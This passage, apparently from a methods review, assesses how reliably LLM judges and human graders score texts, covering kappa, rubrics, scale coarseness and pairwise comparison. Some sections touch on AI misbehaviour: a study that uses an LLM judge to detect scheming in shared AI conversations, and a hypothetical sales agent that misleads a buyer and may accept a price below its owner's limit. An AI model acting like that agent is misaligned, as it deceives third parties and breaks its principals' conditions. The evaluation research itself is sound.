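Two more diagnostics compare the judges with people. One divides the gap in estimated quality between a judge's highest- and lowest-scoring texts by the same gap for human scores. The ratio was above 1 for nearly every judge and task, which Choi and colleagues interpret as judges perceiving a wider range of quality than people do. Disagreement among the people could also raise the ratio, because the model used to estimate quality pulls its estimates towards the average when scores conflict.

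The remaining diagnostic, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the judge's estimates would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones. It doesn't depend on which text has which value, so a judge could have a distance of zero and still rank the texts in the opposite order from people. The plain correlations between judges' and people's scores are easier to interpret, and were between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and near zero for images.

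### Stable scores that people don't share

A model can give an answer almost the same score every time and still agree poorly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models that can run on an evaluator's own computer. They scored 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. GPT-2, a very small and old model, wrote the answers, which covered questions about facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions.

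| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Correlation, reasoning questions only | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA's scores were more stable but less accurate. Stability is a weak test of a judge, because a judge that gave every answer a 60 would pass.

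Unlike the law students' scores in the European Court study, these human scores are a firm standard for the model judges, because their average correlation with one another was 0.967. That is surprisingly high for quality ratings on a 100-point scale, but GPT-2's answers had a median length of only 77 characters, and perhaps most were plainly right or wrong. If so, the judges failed on an easy task. These judges are far weaker than the models laboratories now use as judges, so their correlations with the human scores don't apply to those models.

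### Can a judge agree with experts better than they agree with each other?

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used an LLM judge to look for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, in posts on X where people shared conversations with AI systems. The judge scored each post out of 9. A 5 means there is clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post's credibility is open to some doubt. The scale therefore combines a judgement about what the system was doing with one about how good the evidence is.

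Two experts scored 52 posts with the same rubric, and their scores had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. Their consensus was the average of their scores, except on posts where they differed by more than two points, which they discussed. Nine language models then scored every post three times. Each model's agreement with itself between runs was high, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.98. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, and it also agreed best with the experts' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77. Five of the other models had kappas of 0.60 or below with the consensus.

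Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that 0.77 exceeds the agreement between the two experts. As with the program trained on argument-quality scores, this doesn't show that the model grades better than an expert, because its scores were compared with an average, which is easier to match than one person's scores.

The size of this advantage can be estimated. Suppose all experts have the same average and spread of scores, make independent errors, and agree with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of $\kappa$. One more expert of the same quality should agree with the average of *m* experts at

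$$\kappa_m = \frac{2m\kappa}{m + 1 + (m-1)\kappa}$$

With two experts and a kappa of 0.70, this gives 0.76. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore did about as well as a third expert would have, which is a good result for such a difficult judgement.

The kappa of 0.70 is also uncertain. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the 95 percent confidence interval with 52 posts runs from about 0.53 to 0.82. The researchers picked the best of nine models on the same posts they used to measure its agreement, so some of its lead may be luck.

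The test is weaker evidence of how the judge performed in use. The researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with no evidence of any. Clear cases were much rarer in the full collection, where only 895 of 183,420 posts scored 5 or more. If the judge had wrongly given a 5 to one post in 400, about 460 of those 895 would be errors, and a test on 52 posts can't detect an error that rare.

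One-point errors matter too. Of the 698 incidents left after the researchers removed duplicates, 516 scored exactly 5. A judge that was one point stricter would have discarded nearly three quarters of the incidents. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the experts might have fallen only a little, because the coefficient gives very little weight to a one-point disagreement on a ten-point scale.

### Where the average hides a failure

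In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three experts as judges of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The model and the experts each answered between three and nine of 21 questions about each conversation, on scales of three, five or seven points. The median quadratic weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the model and the experts' median score.

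The formula allows a fairer comparison. It assumes an average and not a median, so the expected values in the table are approximate.

| What the graders scored | Two experts | One more expert with the panel (expected) | LLM judge with the panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence of scheming, out of 9 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Empathic communication, median of 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Encouraging the other person to elaborate, 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
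| Showing understanding by paraphrasing, 1–5 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Dismissing the other person's emotions, 1–5 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

On a typical question, the judge did somewhat worse than a fourth expert. It did very well on whether the helper encouraged the other person to elaborate, which a grader can largely settle by looking for questions. It did badly on whether the helper dismissed the other person's emotions. For example, the experts counted "we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats a personal trouble as universal. Each question covers only 50 conversations, so its figure is imprecise, but a drop from 0.59 to 0.17 is hard to attribute to chance alone. The poor result on dismissiveness is a serious weakness because an evaluator of a chatbot companion would particularly want to find dismissive replies.

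The judge tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two sets of kappas. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that LLM judges are generally reliable in the same situations as experts. Part of the pattern would appear with any grader, because the experts' median score contains more error when they disagree and is therefore harder to match.

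The judge agreed with the experts much more closely than untrained crowd workers did. The published kappas between the crowd and the experts on the 21 questions have a median of 0.33, although one passage gives the median as 0.20. The crowd workers also gave higher scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

It is less clear that the experts were right. Several questions were about how far a reply would make the person who had shared a problem feel understood, accepted or cared for. For six of these questions, that person had also rated the reply. The experts' median kappa with those ratings was only 0.11, while the crowd's was 0.33. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and people seeking support may both rate generously. That is possible, but a person knows better than an expert whether a reply made them feel understood. A judge that closely matches the experts can therefore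 still be wrong about how a reply made that person feel.

### Literal readings

Interpreting what someone meant is close to inferring intent from a transcript. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five language models write one-sentence explanations of what a speaker in an interview with a mathematics teacher was trying to express. Three people scored 60 of these explanations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, nuance and coherence.

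The intraclass correlation was between 0.49 and 0.55 for a single person and between 0.74 and 0.78 for the average of three. These figures may be slightly high because the researchers used the form of the coefficient that ignores differences in how harshly people score. Three of the four people scored each sentence, so its average depended partly on which three scored it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the judge. Han and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between its average scores for the five models and the human averages, which is far from statistically significant with only five models. The judge and the human graders ranked the same two models lowest, and the researchers conclude that LLM judges are suitable for screening out weak models. This is a reasonable use, but the evidence for it is slight. Two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two one time in ten.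 One of the two lowest-ranked models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also frequently broke off in mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to notice.

The judge was of little help in comparing individual sentences. It gave 59 of the 60 the maximum score for coherence. Its faithfulness scores varied more, but they often differed from the human scores for a recognisable reason. When an interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model explained that the interviewer was astonished. The human raters gave this explanation an average of 4.89. The judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer hadn't stated any astonishment.

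The judge was partly following its instructions, which defined faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and avoiding unsupported information, while the people were scoring whether the sentence captured what the speaker meant. This difference matters for detecting deceptive intent, because a judge that considers only what a text states would not flag the van agent's message to the buyer as misleading.

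### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

A second language model may not expose the first one's mistakes, because the two can share errors. In Tiwari's results, LLaMA's scores correlated with the human average at 0.275 and Qwen's at 0.340. If the two models' scores had nothing in common except the quality that people saw in the answers, they should correlate with each other at about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. The actual correlation was 0.53, so the scores of two models from different companies both reflected something in the answers that nine people hadn't rewarded. Both models also gave scores that were too high.

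Answer length wasn't the cause here, since it correlated only weakly with score (0.09 for LLaMA, −0.11 for Qwen and 0.16 for the human graders). However, the longest answer had only 365 characters, so these correlations are weak evidence about reasoning traces several pages long.

A preference can be much stronger when all the texts are good. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The students chose the better story on five qualities, such as authenticity and empathy, and then overall. An LLM judge scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same qualities, and the story with the higher average won.

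| Pairs | Students' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The researchers describe this as a strong bias towards reasoning models. The totals exaggerate it because they compare individual readers' votes with the judge's verdicts on whole pairs. If 55 percent of readers favoured the reasoning model's story in every pair, a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would choose that story all 60 times. The judge's verdicts on the GPT pairs could therefore reflect only the students' mild preference, applied consistently.

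The DeepSeek pairs are better evidence because the judge and the students leaned towards different models. But the students' 42.9 percent has a 95 percent interval from 27 to 58, which includes an even split, and they hardly agreed with one another (alpha 0.07). The study shows that the judge was far more decisive than the students had reason to be, but not which DeepSeek model wrote the better stories.

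The researchers had validated this judge on older stories with human scores, where its rank correlation with the average human score was 0.64. That figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because they had chosen the best model and prompt for each quality on the same stories. The older stories also varied more in how good they were, and a judge that can tell good stories from bad ones may still be unable to predict which of two good ones people would prefer. An evaluator who validates a judge on transcripts of very mixed quality has the same problem when comparing two strong models.

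These results can't be explained by judges favouring text from their own family of models, as they are sometimes suspected of doing, because the judges were Llama and Qwen models and the stories came from OpenAI and DeepSeek models. The judges' preference partly followed sentence length, but the students' choices were also correlated with it (−0.59, in favour of shorter sentences), so responding to a surface feature doesn't by itself show that a judge has judged badly.

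### Mathematical proofs

Proofs can be graded against a firmer standard than stories or sympathy, because a proof either establishes its conclusion or has a gap. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five language models attempt 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. They recruited 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, to grade attempts at problems only from their own fields. The grading took more than 1,000 hours.

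The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A score of 0.25 means the proof has a fundamental logical failure, and 0.9 means it is sound but has faults in its presentation. Proofs pass with 0.9 or more. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Graders had to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution. The researchers needed a scale for partial success and a procedure for disputes even though correctness has a strict definition here.

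Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs with sampling turned off, and several gave higher scores than the experts did. The average inflation reached 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. The judges had detailed rubrics that the experts had revised to match their own standards, so a lack of criteria doesn't explain the difference.

As a judge, Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7 percent. If both rates cover the same proofs, the model passed at least about 70 percent of the proofs that the experts failed, since it failed only 9.8 percent of all the proofs and the experts failed 32.3 percent.

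An evaluator can't correct this by subtracting the average inflation from every score. A perfect proof already has the maximum score of 1, so only faulty proofs get inflated scores. Subtracting 0.2 would mark down the sound proofs and still leave many faulty ones with too much credit. The inflation also makes weak solvers look closer to strong ones than they are.

The way the proofs are written may be the cause. Gonzalez and colleagues report that some judges reward persuasive language unsupported by sound logic, and cite earlier audits in which judges relied more on style than on mathematical understanding. A language model can produce the phrases of a rigorous proof without the argument, much as the van agent could write an orderly plan that ends at a forbidden price.

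Two of the judges had helped to write the rubrics. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted them and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them before the experts revised them. These two models may therefore have applied the criteria more easily than the other judges did.

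## Would a coarser scale, or comparing pairs, be more reliable?

Most of the graders described so far gave each text a number, but an evaluator can keep the same criteria and ask for a pass or fail, or for a choice between two transcripts. On a coarser scale, graders give the same grade more often, but their grades usually become less reliable. Comparing pairs removes some causes of disagreement, but it takes more reading and doesn't show whether either transcript is good enough.

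### What fewer points do to agreement

Suppose two graders each form an impression of every transcript's quality. Their impressions follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.70. If they report them on a five-point scale and use every grade equally often, they will give the same grade to about 40 percent of the transcripts. If they pass the better half and fail the rest, they will agree on 75 percent. For impressions that correlate at *r*, a split down the middle gives

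$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

Kappa for pass and fail is therefore 0.49, while quadratic weighted kappa for the five grades is 0.65. The two coefficients are comparable here because each equals the plain correlation between the two graders' answers. The coarser scale is less reliable because it gives an outstanding transcript the same label as one that barely passes, while graders can still disagree about whether transcripts near the line pass.

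This calculation assumes that graders form the same impression whatever scale they use, which may not be true. The Melbourne graders had trouble telling "fair" from "good", and they might have made fewer errors on a scale without that distinction.

### The same items on three scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks. The students used each scale in a separate session, with about a week or more between sessions. The table shows the ICC for absolute agreement between the students' and the models' average scores.

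| What the graders scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Answers to open-ended requests | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

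Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but coarseness can't explain this. Graders could use fractions on every scale, so 0 to 5 allowed as many different grades as 0 to 100. Agreement was also lowest on the middle scale, not the widest one. Li and colleagues suggest that the range of numbers changes how graders calibrate their scores, which is plausible, but they did not test it. For example, people and models may give 7 out of 10 to work of different quality.

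The evidence that the 0 to 10 scale does worst is stronger than the evidence that the 0 to 5 scale does best. The 0 to 10 scale had the lowest agreement in five of the six tasks, while the 0 to 5 scale's overall lead, 0.853 against 0.840, is small for 150 items.

Most of these tasks don't involve grading reasoning. The instructions for moral choices mention coherent reasoning and depth, but the example item is a bare decision, "I refuse to kill the enemy combatant", with no argument to assess. The closest task is the last one in the table, MT-Bench, a set of chatbot requests that includes reasoning problems. Its instructions cover correctness and depth. The 0 to 10 scale did best on it, but with only 25 items the order could easily be due to chance. These results give little reason to prefer any of the three for evaluating reasoning.

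Li and colleagues' results give a better reason not to convert scores between scales. After they rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, agreement between the same model's scores on the three scales averaged 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, since the models sampled their answers at random.

### Merging grades into pass and fail

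Evaluators can also collect fine grades and merge them afterwards, as Duan and Li did with their peer-review scores. Merging discards information, so evaluators need more transcripts to compensate. If quality is normally distributed, detecting a small difference between two AI models takes about 57 percent more transcripts with pass/fail grades split at the median than with the full scores. If only the top tenth pass, it takes nearly three times as many as with the full scores.

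Merged grades are also hard to compare between studies that use different pass marks. Suppose one model gets a 3 on every transcript, and another gets a 1 on half of them and a 5 on the rest. Their pass rates are 100 and 50 percent if the pass mark is 3, but 0 and 50 percent if it is 4. Two studies could therefore rank the models in opposite orders, and a reader who has only the pass rates can't convert one result into the other.

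*AgentJudgeBench* shows how much the cut-off can matter in real data. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges assess AI agents' plans for using software tools. Each judge scored a plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria, such as the order of the steps. A program calculated the reference score by comparing the plan with a correct one. The pair of judges that agreed least, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, gave the same verdict 70.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. Nearly all their disagreements involved a 0.5.

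Based on the published counts, these two judges would agree 97 percent of the time if 0.5 counted as a pass and 73 percent of the time if it counted as a fail. Kappa is about 0.3 either way, so agreement reaches 97 percent mostly because neither judge gave many 0s.

Verma and colleagues also removed the middle verdict in another way, turning each 0.5 into a 0 if the reference score was below 0.5 and into a 1 otherwise. This counted every 0.5 as correct, so a judge that always answered 0.5 would have had a perfect score. The judges' new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.03. GPT-OSS-20B, which answered 0.5 in 26.5 percent of cases, rose from fifth to first, while QwQ-32B, which did so in 15.2 percent, fell from first to fourth.

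The paper acknowledges that this procedure inflates the scores of judges that hedge, but still concludes that the middle verdict carries information. That doesn't follow, because a judge that answered 0.5 at random would have gained in the same way. A fairer test would be to ask the judges again with only two verdicts allowed. With six judges, a correlation of 0.03 is also compatible with a strong positive or negative relation. There is still a good case for keeping the middle verdict, because an evaluator can merge grades later but can't recover distinctions that the judges never recorded.

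### Turning choices into a scale

A grader who compares two transcripts doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, explains how such choices can produce a scale. In his theory, a grader's impression of an item varies a little from one look to the next, and the grader prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression. The better item nearly always wins when the two are far apart in quality, but the worse one often wins when they are close, so the share of wins shows how far apart they are.

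Thurstone assumed that impressions vary normally. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 has a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}, \qquad \ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the positions of the two items on the scale. Suppose graders compare the strategies in three van sales, P, Q and R, 15 times for each pair:

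| Pair | Wins | Odds | Distance (log of the odds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P against Q | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Q against R | 10–5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| P against R | 12–3 | 4 | 1.39 |

Setting R at 0 puts Q at 0.69 and P at 1.39. The third result fits the first two exactly, because the distances from P to Q and from Q to R add up to the distance from P to R.

Real results rarely fit this well, so a program finds the positions that make the recorded wins most probable. If P had beaten R only 9–6, the best positions for neighbouring transcripts would be 0.37 apart instead of 0.69. If R had beaten P 10–5, the graders would have preferred P to Q, Q to R and R to P, a cycle that no single scale can represent. Each transcript would have won 15 of its 30 comparisons, so the model would put all three at the same point.

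Comparing pairs removes the effect of differences in graders' severity. In the Rasch model described earlier, a grader's severity counts equally against both transcripts, so it cancels when the grader compares them. The comparison also doesn't depend on the boundaries between grades. In the earlier example with three graders and four van sales, severity accounted for 43 percent of the variance.

Comparing the two transcripts side by side would not have settled the rest of that disagreement, because graders A and B would still have preferred different ones.

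### How many comparisons does it take?

Education researchers call this method comparative judgement and use it to mark essays and other student work. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 such assessments. Reliability was generally high but varied widely. A reliability of 0.70 takes roughly 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

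Comparing each of 100 transcripts 14 times takes 700 comparisons and 1,400 readings, so the method should be compared with the average of many grades rather than one person's grade. That average can also be highly reliable, as it was for the 15 Melbourne graders, but students' work and intelligence reports are too different for these results to show which method is better.

To save effort, some systems use adaptive pairing, in which a program pairs items that seem close in quality, because comparing a brilliant essay with a hopeless one has a predictable result and adds little information. Critics object that this inflates the usual reliability figure, scale separation reliability, which is the share of variance in the estimated positions that isn't due to estimation error. In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment showed in simulations that the figure could be high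 even when the judgements were random.

Suppose graders toss a coin for each pair. A transcript that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners. It wins about half of those comparisons, so it looks like an average member of a strong group. It is seldom compared with the early losers, so few results correct the gap between the groups, and the statistic counts that gap as a real difference in quality.

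Defenders of adaptive pairing reply that real graders don't judge at random, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, and that a flaw in the statistic doesn't make the ranking wrong. Both points are reasonable, but we can't use them to work out how reliable a particular assessment was. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, name a second widely used measure, split-halves reliability, which correlates the scales from two halves of the graders. If the two halves work separately, each with its own pairings, random judgements would give a correlation near zero.

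### Language models comparing pairs

Some recent evidence favours comparison for LLM judges too. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether five judges could recognise when a chatbot's reply makes appropriate use of a user's history. Each of 403 pairs contained an appropriate reply and a matching one with an error. The judges gave the appropriate reply the higher score in 63.0 percent of pairs when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and chose it in 89.0 percent when they saw both replies together.

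Most of that gap comes from ties. The two replies got the same score in 35.9 percent of pairs, and the judges scored the wrong reply higher in only about 1 percent. Breaking the ties at random would have made separate scoring right in 81 percent of pairs. A finer scale might have done better still, which is another argument against a coarser one.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, tested whether judges agree on which AI systems are better. Reliability with only one judge has an upper limit, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the error due to judges' preferences for particular systems. When six current models scored answers from 0 to 5, this limit ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across four sets of tasks. When four judges chose between each system's answer and one from GPT-4o-mini, the limit was 0.99 (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.00).

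The comparison test covered only 11 systems, some of them old and easy to tell from the rest. Without the models from 2023, the limit was still at least 0.95, but the interval went as low as 0.82, below three of the four limits for separate scores. On MT-Bench, the limit for separate scores also rose, from 0.62 to 0.80, when the judges used the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some tasks. All three changed together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the longer scale.

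Comparing pairs can also make a judge easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), answers contained features that LLM judges favor but that don't make the answers better. These features reversed about 35 percent of the judges' choices between pairs, but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by separate scores. In reasoning traces, a confident style could be such a feature.

The order of the answers also affects which one wins. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement claimed in 53 published comparisons was smaller, at 7.0 points. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting 8.6 points from every system shown first would not correct for it. Evaluators can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, which takes twice as many judgements.

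A judge can also change its choice when it compares the same pair again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The answers' separate scores were nearly equal, so Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can produce a winner even when there is no real difference in quality. But both sets of answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left the scores little room to differ. Each judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times on more than a quarter of the questions, so those preferences were at least repeatable.

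Yagubyan also reports that one judge favoured the first answer on 72 percent of the questions. This is weak evidence of an order effect. The order was random, but "A" seems to mean both the answer shown first and one model's answer, so the judge may have preferred that model's answers.

Pairwise comparisons can also form cycles, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found cycles in 4 to 8 percent of cases with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, most often when the models that wrote the answers were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from random choices. Both judges are old, so these rates probably overstate the problem for current ones.

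Cycles matter most when every system is compared with the same opponent, because a different opponent may change the ranking. Xu and colleagues instead compared every system with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

Some apparent inconsistencies are not errors. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *TrustJudge* that one judge, Llama-3.1-70B, gave inconsistent preferences in 15.2 percent of the groups of answers they tested. They found that most inconsistencies involved ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. A careful judge could do the same if the differences between A and B and between B and C were each too small to notice, but the difference between A and C was large enough.

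### Where is the pass mark?

Comparing transcripts can't show whether any of them is good enough. If all three van agents had planned to sell below the owner's limit, one would still have ranked first. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between positions, so adding 5 to every position leaves the predicted wins unchanged, and no number on the scale has a fixed meaning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' mathematical solutions, therefore treats scoring each solution separately as particularly important for rubric-based grading and educational feedback, which need absolute judgements.

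An evaluator can add a pass mark by including a few transcripts that experts have already judged to be just acceptable. Any transcript ranked above them passes. The pass mark then depends on a small number of absolute judgements, which experts can make more carefully than if they had to judge hundreds of transcripts. However, any mistake in those judgements shifts the pass mark for the whole set.

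Judgements of deceptive intent need the same kind of fixed point, because a ranking doesn't show whether any of the transcripts is deceptive. If graders ranked 100 honest transcripts by deceptiveness, one would still be ranked the most deceptive.

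## How far does a rubric help?

A rubric helps most when its criteria name things that graders can find in the text. Graders then agree more often, but they may be agreeing about something other than the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

### Three rubrics for the van sale

The simplest rubric for the van transcript is one instruction: "Rate the strategic quality of the agent's reasoning from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)." With only this instruction, one grader gave the agent a 4 and the other a 2.

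An evaluator can add an anchor to each score, which is a description or example that fixes what that point of the scale means:

| Score | Anchor |
|---:|---|
| 1 | The agent has no plan, or its plan breaks one of the owner's conditions. |
| 2 | It plans its price, but not how to respond to anything the buyer may do. |
| 3 | It also plans a response to one thing the buyer may do. |
| 4 | It plans for at least two, including the buyer's discovery of the fault. |
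| 5 | It also compares its plan with an alternative and gives a reason for its choice. |

The agent plans to open at $9,000, come down slowly and settle above $8,000. One grader now gives it a 2, and the other gives it a 3 because coming down slowly is a response to a buyer who haggles. They still disagree, but by one point instead of two, and the evaluator can resolve the disagreement by saying in the rubric whether haggling counts.

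The third rubric is a list of yes-or-no items with weights:

| Item | Weight | Van agent |
|---|---:|---|
| States an opening price | 2 | yes |
| Keeps to the owner's minimum | 3 | yes |
| Plans its concessions | 2 | yes |
| Plans what to do if the buyer discovers the fault | 3 | no |
| Compares the plan with an alternative | 2 | no |
| Relies on a false figure | −2 | no |

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe software that turns such a list into a score:

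$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item *i*, and $v_i$ is 1 if the transcript meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator includes only the positive weights, and a negative result counts as 0. The van agent scores 7/12, or 0.58.

Education researchers call a rubric holistic if it gives one overall score and analytic if it scores each criterion separately. The first two van rubrics are holistic, and the checklist is analytic.

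Anchors work best when they turn a quality into something countable. The Discourse Quality Index (Steenbergen et al., *Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003) does this for speeches in parliament. A demand without a reason scores 0 for justification. A reason with no clear link to the demand scores 1, one complete link scores 2, and two or more score 3. Coders can apply this wording fairly mechanically, but a speaker with two weak arguments scores higher than one with a single excellent argument.

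Descriptions don't guarantee agreement, as the Melbourne graders' difficulties with the ICD 203 rubric show.

### Why separate items raise agreement

The two van graders agreed on the facts but not on their importance. With the checklist, the evaluator sets the weight of each fact once, so the graders no longer have to judge its importance in each transcript.

Adding up several items can also cancel random errors, but only if the items are related. Suppose two graders answer six equally weighted items, each of which half the transcripts meet, and their answers to the same item correlate at 0.6. If the items have nothing to do with one another, the graders' totals also correlate at 0.6, so adding them up has gained nothing. If transcripts that meet one item tend to meet the others, so that answers to different items correlate at 0.2, the totals correlate at

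$$\frac{6 \times 0.6 + 30 \times 0.2}{6 + 30 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

where 30 is the number of ways to pair an item with a different one, counting both orders.

A halo effect can more than undo this gain. Suppose it raises the correlation between one grader's answers to different items to 0.4. If the correlation across graders stays at 0.2, the denominator becomes 6 + 30 × 0.4, and the totals correlate at only 0.53.

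For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch's software has an LLM judge assess each item in a separate call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the cheaper practice of putting several items in one call. On research reports, this made little consistent difference. On long records of coding sessions, all six judges were less accurate with four or five items per call, often by ten points or more. The cause could be distraction as well as the halo effect, since the judge has to search a very long text for several things at once.

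### What a checklist can miss

Graders agree most easily on whether a transcript contains a particular feature, but the feature can be present without the quality it was meant to indicate. For example, the van agent could add, "If the buyer notices the gearbox, I'll deal with it." A literal grader would credit the agent with a plan in case the buyer finds the fault, although the sentence doesn't say what the agent would do.

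The same problem appears in program code. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write tests for existing software. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes e-mail, using a case in which the correct result was 0. When the researchers replaced the function with one that only returned 0, the agent's tests still passed. A grader checking only whether the function had tests would have missed the fault. The researchers caught it because they ran the tests on the broken version as well as grading the code against a checklist.

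A second weakness is that the choice of weights can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose another agent considers an inspection, the buyer's anger and a claim for damages, compares several plans, and then accepts the forbidden $7,000. If it meets the items on the opening price, the fault and the alternative, it also scores 7/12. Raising the weight of the owner's minimum from 3 to 4 puts the original agent ahead, while raising the weight of the fault item to 4 puts the other agent ahead. Neither transcript contains evidence about which weight is right.

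No weight is really adequate for a condition as firm as the owner's minimum, because the agent can make up for breaking it with points elsewhere. Raghavendra and colleagues avoid this by making some items compulsory, so that an agent's work fails if it misses any of them. Their rubrics for questions about a codebase have 10.5 items on average, all compulsory. But a single grading error can then change the result. If a judge wrongly fails 2 percent of the items that an answer meets, an answer that meets all ten compulsory items will fail about 18 percent of the time.

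A checklist can also penalise good reasoning that its writer did not foresee. Suppose an agent suggests repairing the gearbox for $1,200 before the sale, because a sound van would sell for $2,000 more. This may be the best plan, but a literal grader would fail it on the item about the buyer discovering the fault, because the repair would already have removed the fault.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by allowing other solutions, as QEDBENCH did for mathematical proofs. Raghavendra and colleagues removed rubric items that at least two of three experts marked as invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. They also told the judge to treat anything after "such as" in an item as an example, so an agent could meet the item in another way.

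### How reliable are single items?

Peng and colleagues tested item-level grading on 2,458 cases, each pairing an AI agent's work with one yes-or-no item. The work was either a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, or the full record of a coding session, averaging 49,400. Hired annotators and a separate internal group each labelled every case. The two groups agreed on 90.4 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, and the researchers rechecked the rest to decide the final labels.

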